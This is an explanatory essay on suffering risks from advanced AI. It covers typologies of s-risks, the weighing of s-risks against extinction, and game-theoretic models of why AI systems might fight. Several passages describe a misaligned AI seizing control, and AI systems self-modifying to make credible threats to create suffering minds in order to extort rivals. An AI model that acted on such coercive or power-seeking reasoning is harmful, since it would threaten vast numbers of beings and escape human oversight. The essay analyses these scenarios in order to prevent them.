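# Suffering risks and conflict between AI systems as a priority in AI strategy

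## What suffering risks are and where the concern came from

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The idea developed among longtermists, who think influencing the far future is a moral priority because most of the beings who will ever live may live then. If civilisation spreads into space, there could be astronomically many of them, and many could be artificial minds running on computers. Some longtermists think suffering on that scale would be the worst outcome of advanced AI, and that its most likely cause is threats and conflict between powerful AI systems. They consider preventing such suffering at least as important as preventing human extinction.

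No s-risk is known to have occurred. Writers on the subject often cite factory farming as a precedent. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to the count in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Even this falls short of the definition in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which reserves the term for suffering that exceeds the present amount by several orders of magnitude.

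### S-risks and existential risks

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the older concept of existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction is the standard case, but the term also covers a universe full of misery, because that counts as lost potential too.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected to this lumping together in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the source of the definition above. In their example, the future already holds 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Humanity loses almost none of its potential, so the event is an s-risk but not an existential risk. Bostrom has also estimated that a single star could support 10^25 minds,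 a figure that Sotala and Gloor cite in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) alongside the possibility that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies.

Human extinction that left the universe empty would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An AI that seized control from humanity and then used suffering minds to run its industries would be both.

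Bostrom had sorted risks on a chart by scope (how many they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each one affected). One person's death is personal in scope and terminal in severity, and extinction is global and terminal. His 2013 version included another column, "hellish", but gave no concrete outcome for it. Sotala and Gloor filled it in, with torture followed by death at the personal level and a "global hellscape" at the global level. On this chart, the worst s-risks are the worst existential risks, and Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, introduced them this way to an audience in Boston. He or his colleagues qualified the claim in 2019. If a universe is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering may say that humanity has fulfilled its potential. On that view, an s-risk has come true without an existential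 catastrophe. How far the two categories overlap therefore depends partly on one's values.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three outcomes that the single word can refer to. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome, they do so when everyone who will ever live is counted. The example with 10^25 unhappy beings is an astronomical suffering outcome but is far from being either of the other two. Most value systems imply that all three are worth avoiding, but they differ greatly in what they would justify giving up to avoid the first.

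### A definition that moved

Early definitions used a fixed threshold. Sotala and Gloor, and Daniel in his talk, defined s-risks as involving severe suffering on an astronomical or cosmic scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In a settled universe, this threshold is very low. With 10^25 minds around one star, a tiny proportion of bad lives is enough to pass it, so nearly every large future contains an s-risk and the term no longer helps people decide which dangers to work on first.

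Around 2019 the research group behind these texts changed the wording of the definition. The published notes of Daniel's talk now include both versions, with the new one at the top. The new version requires the amount of suffering to be significant relative to *expected future suffering*, which is the probability-weighted amount of suffering in the future, counting only suffering that people today could reduce. A catastrophe that would cause far more suffering than all of history may therefore fail to qualify if the future is likely to hold vastly more suffering from other causes.

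Under the newer definition, whether the event in the 10^25 example is an s-risk depends on how much suffering one expects in the future, which the example doesn't specify. If one expects 10^30 suffering beings anyway, another 10^25 is negligible. The event qualifies only if expected suffering is not far above the 10^25 level, or if one uses the older definition.

A second difficulty arises when an enormous disaster is almost certain to happen. Expected future suffering already includes it, so its occurrence raises the expectation very little, and on a literal reading of the definition it would not be an s-risk. Comparing the total suffering in the disaster with the expectation, rather than the increase the disaster brings, resolves this difficulty and is presumably what the definition means.

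### Three types, with AI in each

The usual classification is Baumann's, and it goes by mechanism.

*Incidental* s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal produces a lot of suffering and the agents in charge are indifferent, or would rather avoid it but will not accept a less efficient method. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, and Baumann (2017) remarks that technological capacity and indifference were enough to produce it. The standard AI example is the "suffering subroutine". Pain evolved as a way to steer animals' behaviour, and an advanced AI that builds large numbers of worker programs might find that something like pain works well for steering them, without aiming to hurt them. A related worry is "mind crime", Bostrom's term for an AI running simulations of people or animals so detailed that the simulated beings are conscious. Both examples assume that software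 can suffer, which remains controversial among philosophers. Sotala and Gloor point out that the risk also depends on what suffering requires. If it requires a specific kind of self-model, suffering subroutines may be rare, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI could create them in huge numbers without any particular reason to.

*Agential* s-risks are those in which agents cause suffering on purpose, out of malice or to carry out a threat. They include suffering caused by sadism, hatred of an outgroup or the wish for revenge. They also include the case central to this subject, in which one AI system creates suffering minds, or threatens to, in order to force another to give way. Daniel instead lists accident, conflict and evil intent as separate routes, and thinks that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The distinction between conflict and evil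 intent matters because an agent can carry out a threat to win a concession without necessarily valuing the suffering itself.

*Natural* s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as the hunger, disease and predation of wild animals, if this were common on many planets. AI could contribute only by failing to act, since an AI-run civilisation might be able to relieve such suffering but not do so because its goals don't include it. If that civilisation spread wildlife to new planets, the s-risk would be incidental rather than natural. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying type because there is no sign of alien life and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

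He calls his examples informed guesses and warns that together they might make up only a small fraction of all s-risks. The typology is a way to search for dangers, but it provides no evidence about how likely any of them is.

### Some vocabulary for AI and conflict

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Most worries about extinction from AI involve transformative systems that are misaligned and powerful enough to take control.

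A *threat* is one party's announcement that it will harm another, at some loss to itself, unless the other gives something up. If two AI systems are in a dispute over a resource and only one of them cares about suffering, the other could threaten to create a great number of suffering minds unless the first withdraws. Althaus and Gloor noted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that a contest between a compassionate side and an uncompassionate one invites this tactic.

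But creating the minds takes computing power, and the second system gains nothing by doing it once the first has refused, so the first has reason to doubt the threat. To remove that doubt, the second needs a *credible commitment*, which means binding itself to a future action in a way that others can verify and therefore believe. It might, for instance, rewrite its own program so that it must carry out the threat, and let the first system inspect the program. But the first system may already have bound itself never to yield to threats. If each commits before learning what the other did, the second carries out the threat. It wastes computing power, and the first sees the outcome it most wanted to prevent. Both would have been better off splitting the resource. An outcome that is worse for all parties than some available deal is called a *bargaining failure*, and war is a familiar example among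 humans.

This scenario doesn't require misalignment. The threatening system might be faithfully serving owners who want the resource, and the suffering follows from how the two sides bargain. This helps explain why DiGiovanni holds that solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. It may not be necessary because a misaligned AI might wipe out humanity and cause little suffering afterwards. Good values can even make matters worse. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goals fail their safety checks, but they caution against "reduce suffering" because rival systems would then have an incentive to create suffering to coerce it.

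### The early history, to 2019

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Tomasik had written about the suffering of wild animals and about whether parts of a computer program could suffer. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011; revised until 2019), he concluded that space colonisation would probably increase the total amount of suffering. He put the probability at about 70% if humans or their descendants do colonise space, counting only suffering, not happiness. His scenarios were the spread of wild animals to other planets, sentient simulations, suffering subroutines, and "black swans" that nobody has thought of yet.

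One objection is that aliens might colonise the region if humans do not, and might be crueller. Tomasik answered it with a calculation. He assigned a value of −1 to colonisation by aliens and −0.5 to colonisation guided by humane human values. Q is the probability that uncompassionate forces, such as a rogue AI, take over colonisation from Earth, which would then also be worth −1. The expected value of colonising is −Q − 0.5(1 − Q), or −0.75 if Q is 0.5. The expected value of staying is −P, where P is the probability that aliens would come instead. With Q at 0.5, colonising is better only if P exceeds 0.75, and Tomasik thought a probability that high was hard to defend. All of these inputs are assumptions, and he grants that other values would reverse the result. He remains unsure whether colonising is better or worse than staying.

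He thought that people who shared his concern would almost certainly fail and make enemies if they tried to stop space travel. He proposed a trade instead, in which suffering reducers would leave enthusiasts for space travel free to expand in return for safeguards against suffering. He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which it is better not to defect first. He says he resisted this conclusion until Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, persuaded him. Bargaining was therefore part of the subject early on, though between human factions with different values and not yet between machines.

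Work on the idea was based at the Foundational Research Institute, a small group in Berlin that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The group was part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. Gloor, Daniel and Kaj Sotala worked there. When introducing a podcast with Sotala, the Future of Life Institute described him as an associate researcher who had earlier worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with making smarter-than-human AI safe. In 2017 Daniel knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that focused explicitly on s-risks.

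These people objected that others in their circle who worried about the far future tended to ask whether humanity would go extinct or build a utopia, as if survival guaranteed a good outcome. Althaus and Gloor quoted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which in 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks", and reported that notable effective altruists had privately put the ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. They thought this figure was far too high, but agreed that the expected ratio was above one, and plausibly well above it, for anybody who weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, where some tickets win a utopia and others win unprecedented suffering, and thought somebody should be working to prevent the second kind of outcome.

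Sotala and Gloor extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. They argued that a well-designed superintelligence might be the only thing able to prevent competition from destroying everything people value, or new technology from making vast cruelty easy. A badly designed one could itself cause astronomical suffering, through subroutines that can suffer, mind crime (harm to minds it simulates), or goals that are nearly right but have one terrible flaw. They claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The claim about probability is weaker, because they support it with plausible routes and precedents such as the slave trade and factory farming, which show that the probability is above zero but not how large it is. In a later guide from the same organisation, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks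 seem much less likely than human extinction.

Conflict between AI systems is a minor topic in these works. Tomasik mentions it mainly as a reason an AI might run detailed simulations of warfare. Althaus and Gloor give extortion one sentence. Sotala and Gloor list it as one of four pathways to mind crime, though towards the end of their paper they recommend targeted research on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory.

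## The argument for ranking suffering risks with or above extinction

The argument for prioritizing s-risks combines a moral claim with several claims about the future. The moral claim comes from *suffering-focused ethics*, a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On the milder views, suffering matters several times as much as happiness of the same intensity, while on the absolute ones, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. DiGiovanni adds the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

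In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor say they think s-risks deserve more resources even from people who give suffering only some extra weight. They cite the possible scale of the suffering, the number of separate ways it could come about, the relative ease of avoiding it and the small number of people working on it.

### Scale, routes, tractability and neglect

Settling space gives an agent more resources than anything else it could do, so Althaus and Gloor expect almost any powerful AI system to attempt it, whatever its goals. If even a small share of those resources goes to uses that involve suffering, the total amount of suffering is enormous. DiGiovanni concludes that people can prevent far more suffering by turning the worst futures into typical ones than by making typical futures perfect.

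Suppose, for illustration, that the suffering on Earth, continued indefinitely at today's level, amounts to 1 unit, and that a badly settled galaxy would contain a million units. If the first future has a 50% chance, abolishing all its suffering prevents half a unit on average. Lowering the chance of the second from 1% to 0.9% prevents 1,000 units. The inference is sound if people today can shift that probability, which critics doubt because the effects of present actions become unpredictable within decades. In response, DiGiovanni proposes looking for *persistent states*, conditions that the world would hardly ever leave once it entered them, such as rule by an AI that has made its own goals permanent. Forecasters would then need to predict only which state the world enters, though it may still be very hard to tell which states are worse.

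Althaus and Gloor admit that each particular scenario is speculative, but argue that the prediction of astronomical suffering comes true if any one of them does. With ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 2% probability, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. They also cite psychological research in which people rated "A or B" as less likely than A alone, and suspect the same error leads people to underestimate s-risks.

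But the routes are not independent. Most require that someone settles space, and several require that software can suffer. Suppose all ten require that software can suffer, the probability that it can is 30%, and each route still has an overall probability of 2%. The combined chance then falls to about 15%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 30%. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure whether the probability of each route is closer to 2% or to one in ten thousand, which would give only 0.1% across ten routes. The only track record Althaus and Gloor offer here is biological evolution, which operates without regard to welfare and produced a great deal of misery among wild animals, and they call this weak support.

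They argue for tractability by comparing a utopia to a bullseye. Many things must go right at once to produce vast happiness without vast suffering, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes only requires staying out of certain regions of the target. They therefore recommend starting with *worst-case AI safety*, which means designing AI systems to make the worst failures least likely, before trying to get everything right. DiGiovanni similarly argues that bringing the chance of misalignment close to zero might require fundamental changes in how people build AI, but preventing s-risks might require only coarse control over a system's preferences, such as keeping out vengeful ones.

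This comparison can mislead because a smaller risk leaves less probability to remove. Halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point, while cutting a 10% risk by only a tenth removes a full point. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether s-risks are more solvable than other long-term problems, and adds that a very easy subproblem needs no special effort because other people will solve it anyway.

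Althaus and Gloor's last premise is that s-risks are neglected, since no organisation besides their own focused mainly on them. When few people work on a problem, the best opportunities probably remain. But counting only dedicated organisations understates the total effort. Althaus and Gloor credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with valuable contributions, and DiGiovanni points out that people who try to reduce political polarisation for other reasons might also be reducing s-risks.

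### The exchange-rate test

Whether s-risks should rank above extinction also depends on how a person weighs happiness against suffering. Althaus and Gloor describe this with the *normative exchange rate*, the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. They argue that preventing extinction is good, by a person's own values, only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is greater than that person's exchange rate.

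Let H be the expected happiness in a future that humanity survives to see, S the expected suffering, and N the exchange rate, meaning the units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. If the alternative is an empty universe worth zero, survival is worth H − N × S, which is positive only when H/S is greater than N. If H is 100 and S is 1, survival is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to someone with an exchange rate of 10, but 100 − 1,000 = −900 to someone with a rate of 1,000. On an absolute view, the exchange rate is infinite, so no finite ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough.

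Passing the test shows that preventing extinction is good, but reducing suffering could still be a higher priority. We can use the same quantities to compare the two. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point, and another would remove part of the suffering from the futures in which humanity survives. The table shows how much suffering the second project must remove to do as much good as the first.

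| Exchange rate (N) | Value of survival, at 100 to 1 | Share of future suffering to remove to match one extra point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 110%, so no project could match it |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | −900 | none, since extra survival does harm |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and expects the future to contain 100 times as much happiness as suffering should prioritize preventing extinction, even over abolishing all future suffering. If they instead gave suffering 50 times the weight of happiness, they would still want humanity to survive, but a project that removed 2% of future suffering would be the better choice. Ranking s-risks *with* extinction therefore requires a much weaker view than the belief that extinction would be good.

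The expected ratio of happiness to suffering matters as much as the exchange rate. Althaus and Gloor heard an estimate of a million to one from some effective altruists, and at that ratio survival passes the test even for someone with an exchange rate of 1,000. They reject the estimate mainly because it leaves almost no room for error in the forecaster's model of the future. Suppose someone is 99% sure of the million-to-one forecast and gives a 1% chance that it is worthless and the future holds equal amounts of happiness and suffering. If the total amount of experience is the same either way, the expected ratio falls to about 200 to 1. An optimist could reply that people who deliberately create happy minds would create far more minds than an undirected process would. If the future in the good forecast contains a thousand times as much experience as the alternative, the expected ratio rises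 to about 165,000 to 1.

Althaus and Gloor also suspect wishful thinking. Working towards a utopia is inspiring and fits with our wish to survive, while thinking about vast suffering every day is demoralising and may lead to depression. They add that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of good events. These biases could explain why so few people work on s-risks, but they are poor evidence about the ratio itself. People can also be biased in the other direction, since someone who cannot picture 10^35 happy lives may give them too little weight.

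The expected ratio of happiness to suffering can also be high when most futures contain more suffering than happiness. Althaus and Gloor remark that most expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain enormous amounts of it. If one future in a hundred holds 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, while each of the other 99 holds one unit of happiness and two of suffering, the expected ratio is 51 to 1, even though suffering outweighs happiness in 99 of the 100 futures. A person with an exchange rate of 10 who endorses survival in this case does so only because of the one utopian future.

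### When an AI settles space instead of humanity

The test above compares a populated future with an empty one. That comparison fits a pandemic that kills everybody, but not misaligned AI so well. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably settle space for its own purposes and might create digital minds to do so, in which case the choice is between two populated futures.

A pessimist might give human settlement of space a value of −1. If humanity dies out, others settle space with probability p and are x times as bad, so extinction has an expected value of −p × x. For the pessimist, preventing extinction is good only if p × x is greater than 1. This generalizes Tomasik's calculation about aliens. If a pandemic causes the extinction, the other settlers would have to be aliens or a species that evolves later on Earth. If p is 0.2, they would have to be more than five times as bad as humans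 for prevention to be good. If a misaligned AI causes the extinction, p may be 0.9 or higher, so the AI would only have to be about a tenth worse than humanity.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that space settlement guided by human values would be better, on nearly all moral views, than settlement by an AI with arbitrary values, because the AI would probably not care about the welfare of minds it created as tools. They think preventing extinction by AI is probably good even on the view most sceptical of reducing extinction risk. The people most worried about suffering would therefore have their own reason to work on AI alignment.

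DiGiovanni is less sure that alignment work reduces s-risks. People with ordinary human values might want to spread life through space without doing much about the suffering in it, and an AI that reliably obeyed its owners would also obey a sadistic dictator. Alignment work could also produce a "near miss". Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most misaligned AIs would have no interest in it. But an AI trained to reduce suffering represents it as important, and a small error could leave the AI trying to increase it instead. DiGiovanni concludes that general alignment work is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks, and prefers work aimed at preventing particular failures.

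### From conflict to suffering

Few agents want suffering for its own sake, but conflict can give them a reason to cause it. The route has five steps:

1. Several powerful agents with different goals exist at the same time.
2. At least one of them cares about suffering.
3. Another could gain by threatening to cause suffering, and can make the threat believable.
4. The target refuses, and the other agent carries out the threat.
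5. The resulting suffering is significant relative to expected future suffering.

All five steps have to happen, so the probability shrinks with each one. If each has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 20% each, it is about 0.03%. Counting other routes to an s-risk, as the disjunctive argument does, raises the total probability of an s-risk but doesn't make this route more likely.

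It is unclear whether there will be several powerful agents. If a single AI system gains a decisive lead and prevents any rival from appearing, nobody can threaten it unless it meets another civilisation in space. If control stays divided among companies, states or their AI systems, the first condition is met from the start.

The second condition makes concern for others a weakness. A threat to torture simulated minds would not influence an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so an extortionist would threaten its factories instead. Successful alignment could therefore create a risk of suffering that would not exist if every powerful AI were indifferent to suffering. The target may also be human, since governments and companies that rely on AI systems care about suffering, or at least answer to people who do.

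Althaus and Gloor do not say how often extortion would benefit the extortionist. An extortionist must spend resources to become able to cause harm, and it gains nothing from a target that is known never to give in. It also has alternatives, such as trade or conquest. Its threat must be credible too, and whether advanced AI systems could commit themselves to carrying out a threat is partly a technical question.

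A threat leads to the threatened suffering only when it fails, because the target of a successful threat gives in first. The nuclear powers threatened one another with annihilation throughout the Cold War and never carried it out, but besieging armies did massacre the people of towns that refused to surrender. DiGiovanni grants that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid an outcome that is worse for all of them, but expects the known causes of war between rational human leaders to apply to rational AI systems too.

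The last step requires enormous resources and a reason to keep using them after the target has refused, such as a binding commitment or a reputation to protect. A brief punishment on one planet would probably not count as an s-risk under the newer definition, because it would be too small compared with all the suffering expected in the future.

This route deserves serious attention despite all these conditions because the suffering could be so severe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish minds built as tools, whose welfare is a side effect, from minds built to feel as good or as bad as possible. They expect the second kind to produce far more happiness or misery from the same resources, and they list strategic reasons, alongside altruism and sadism, as motives for building them. An agent choosing a threat has a strong reason to pick whatever its target would hate most. Nobody has measured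 how executed threats compare with suffering among worker programs in likelihood or scale, but if the threats were a hundred times less likely and produced a thousand times as much suffering, they would still account for more expected suffering.

### Whether preventing extinction does good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the fullest case against the pessimists. They adopt the *total view*, on which a future is better the more happiness it contains after subtracting suffering, and adding a happy life improves it. Critics object that this view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world full of tormented people, together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world in which everyone is very happy and nobody suffers. But absolute suffering-focused views also have a repellent implication, since they rank an empty universe above a near-perfect one in which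 a single person is in agony. Neither side can therefore refute the other simply by showing that its theory has such implications.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by asking what would happen if humanity spread through space much as it is today, taking its animals with it. They count three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish and at least a hundred million insects and spiders for each living human. They think most human lives are good, most lives on factory farms are bad and the lives of wild animals may on average be bad. In their model, the future has positive value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Under the square-root rule, a brain with a million times as many neurons as an insect's counts only a thousand times as much, so the misery of small animals outweighs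 human happiness. They say changing other low-confidence assumptions could flip the result again.

They put more trust in an argument that compares what future agents will want with what people today would want after long and well-informed reflection. The two sets of preferences could be *parallel* (both value the same things), *orthogonal* (each is indifferent to what the other values) or *anti-parallel* (one values exactly what the other abhors). Anti-parallel preferences should be rare, because there are vastly more ways for values to be unrelated than to be opposites. Powerful agents will therefore tend to create good things on purpose and bad things only by accident, and deliberate effort produces more than accident does.

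This argument is a good answer to the fear that sadists will rule the future. It is a weaker answer to suffering caused as a side effect, as its proponents acknowledge with the example of factory farming, and it barely addresses threats. Even if two AI systems have preferences that are unrelated rather than opposed, one may find that hurting what the other cares about is the best way to get what it wants. The danger from threats therefore depends on how well future agents bargain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic about this because cooperation usually benefits everyone involved, and a civilisation that avoided extinction long enough to settle space would probably be well coordinated. DiGiovanni's point about rational leaders who go to war directly challenges that assumption, so their disagreement over the value of survival depends partly on an unsolved question in game theory.

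The two sides agree more than one might expect on *option value*, the idea that extinction would deprive wiser descendants of the choice whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this little weight. They argue that descendants wise enough to refrain for moral reasons would probably have settled space humanely, while the indifferent or malicious agents who cause most of the expected harm would not refrain. In their model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, option value adds only 0.07. DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion and adds that civilisations spread over astronomical distances could hardly coordinate if they later changed their minds.

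Two other arguments are meant to persuade pessimists. The first is that the universe may already contain suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve, so survival might reduce the total. DiGiovanni replies that future people may not care about such distant beings, may have other priorities or may prefer to leave nature alone, and that the power to help those beings would also let them cause more harm. The second is that efforts to prevent extinction also prevent smaller catastrophes, after which survivors might develop AI in a more violent and less cooperative world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that this benefit is worth about half as much as avoiding extinction itself. It gives pessimists a good reason to welcome such efforts, but those who mainly want a cooperative world could also work on that directly.

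Their conclusion is more modest than their title. They find efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI robustly positive on many views. But for someone with a strong focus on suffering and firm, unusual moral opinions, they call targeted efforts of this kind "somewhat unexciting or neutral", with high uncertainty.

### Accidental happiness

If an indifferent AI could create suffering minds by accident, it could also create happy ones. Worker programs might run on something like pleasure instead of pain. Taken alone, this symmetry would give an expected ratio of happiness to suffering of about 1 to 1, and accidents would cancel out for anyone who weighs the two equally.

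Althaus and Gloor accept the point in a footnote and give two replies. First, a person who gives suffering even slightly more weight than happiness will still count such futures as bad, because they contain equal amounts of each. Second, happiness worth having may be harder to produce by accident. Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random particles and lasts a few seconds. Many people would see little value in a few seconds of bliss unconnected to any life, but would still be troubled by a few seconds of agony. This second reply will not persuade someone who thinks that any pleasant experience is good, however brief or disconnected.

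Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise a difficulty for both sides. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but digital minds need not have evolved, and nobody knows what their welfare would be like by default. They also think that even a little concern from designers would greatly improve that welfare, because someone who needs a worker program would usually prefer it to be happy if that took little effort.

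An agent that wants something from a compassionate rival could also offer to create happy minds in exchange. It would create them if the negotiation succeeded, whereas a threat to cause suffering would be carried out only if the threat failed. More competent bargaining should therefore produce more happiness relative to suffering, even if the agents care about neither.

### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

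Most people who think about these questions are unsure of their exchange rate. DiGiovanni argues that this uncertainty favours work on s-risks, because extreme suffering is bad under nearly all moral views, while what makes a future good varies between them. A project can then be the best choice for an uncertain person even if it isn't the top choice under any single view they take seriously.

This is hard to quantify because the result depends on which unit is assumed to have the same worth on different moral views. Suppose somebody has 80% confidence in an exchange rate of 1 and 20% in a rate of 1,000, and expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If a unit of happiness has the same worth on both views, survival is worth 99 on the first and −900 on the second, and the weighted average is about −101. If a unit of suffering has the same worth on both, survival is worth 99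 and −0.9, and the average is about 79. Preventing extinction goes from terrible to excellent without any change in the person's beliefs, and neither moral view determines which unit to hold fixed.

Althaus and Gloor avoid the problem with a *moral parliament*. Each moral view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over how to spend the available resources. In the example, the suffering-focused delegates would hold a fifth of the seats. They would probably give up any opposition to preventing extinction in return for money for reducing s-risks, so the resources would be split between the two goals.

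The same reasoning applies between people, and it supports the trade that Tomasik proposed to enthusiasts for space travel. DiGiovanni notes that without such an agreement, lobbying for and against space settlement may cancel out. Althaus and Gloor tell readers who care most about suffering that other people's wish for a long and flourishing future is often legitimate. They advise these readers to complement efforts to ensure humanity's survival instead of fighting them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who want efforts to prevent extinction to be a central part of longtermist work, propose a similar division of labour. They suggest that people with strongly suffering-focused views work on making the future better if humanity survives, for example through worst-case AI safety.

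## Formal models of why capable AI systems might still fight

War is a bargaining failure because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a deal could leave both better off. This makes war between human governments puzzling, and war between AI systems more so, because a system intelligent enough to threaten astronomical suffering should be intelligent enough to see that a deal is better. Several models nevertheless describe how such systems could fight even though each acts rationally.

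### The bargaining range

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) models war as a lottery in which the winner takes the whole prize, the loser gets nothing, and both bear the costs of fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war, so any peaceful split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 is better for both.

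More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. The deals between these limits form the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Unequal strength moves the range without changing its width. If A would win 80% of the time and each side's costs are 10% of the prize, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 70% and 90%, and the range is still 20% of the prize.

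Fearon used this result to criticize some popular explanations of war, such as that no world government stops states from attacking each other, or that both sides may expect a war to bring them more than it costs. Both statements can be true without explaining why the states fight instead of settling. In the example, each side expects a net gain of 40 from fighting but should still prefer to settle for 50. An explanation has to identify what keeps the parties from agreeing on a split they both prefer to fighting.

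The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. Even when a prize looks indivisible, like the Spanish throne in the dispute that triggered the Franco-Prussian War, the parties can in principle pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using a lottery to share out construction contracts.

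Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, extended this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that, apart from a few far-fetched cases, bargaining between agents who maximise expected utility can fail for only three reasons: they have private information that they cannot or will not share, they cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, or they fail to coordinate on one. The argument that this list is complete is informal. Fearon's article covers the first two reasons, and miscoordination is the main addition.

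### Private information

Too much optimism can remove the bargaining range. If A and B each believe they would win with probability 65%, each values war at 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 and will accept nothing less. Together they want at least 110 out of 100, so no deal exists. At 60% each, the only possible deal is an even split, which each side values the same as war. The range disappears when the two estimates sum to more than 100% plus the combined cost of war as a share of the prize.

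The two estimates cannot both be right. Fearon accepts an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that fully rational agents with the same evidence would reach the same estimate. Any disagreement must then come from private information, such as knowledge of one's own weapons, plans or willingness to accept losses. Private information alone does not explain why the disagreement persists, since the two sides could share what they know. But each could get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says.

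War can also result when nobody's estimate is mistaken. Suppose A makes one final offer without knowing how much B minds fighting. War would cost a determined B 10 and a reluctant B 40, so a determined B will accept no less than 40 and a reluctant B no less than 10. If A offers 40, B accepts in either case and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, a reluctant B accepts and A keeps 90, but a determined B fights, and the war is worth 40 to A. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks the probability that B is reluctant is above 40%. At 70%, the low offer is worth an average of 75 to A, so A knowingly accepts a 30% risk of war. A determined B cannot prevent this by announcing its determination, since a reluctant B would announce the same thing.

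In a 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk went further than Fearon and questioned whether high intelligence would make agents agree even in principle. Many models of an agent may fit everything observed about it, especially if the agent has reasons to hide how it works. Two very intelligent systems could therefore start from different assumptions about each other and keep disagreeing, for instance about whether a threat is credible.

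### Promises that will not hold

Suppose now that A and B know everything about each other, including that B is growing stronger. They are equally strong today, but next year B would win a war 80% of the time. By then a war will be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to A, so B will be able to push A's share down to about 10. If A attacks today, it gets 50 − 10 = 40. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gives A 45 and B 55 to a war today, but B could break it next year, so A attacks.

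Fearon argues that the shift in power does not by itself explain such preventive wars, because the two sides could still agree on a deal that takes the shift into account. The war happens because B cannot bind its future self to the deal. Clifton notes that B could solve the problem if it could commit to staying weak or to compensating A for its weaker bargaining position. Drawing lots for an indivisible prize also requires commitment, because after the draw the loser has no reason to accept the result instead of fighting unless it has bound itself in advance.

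### Incompatible demands

The ability to make binding commitments would prevent wars of this kind, but it can cause others. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Checking the other side's commitment takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. If the resource is worth 100, their demands total 120, so they fight and get 40 each instead of the 50 each they could have had by splitting it evenly.

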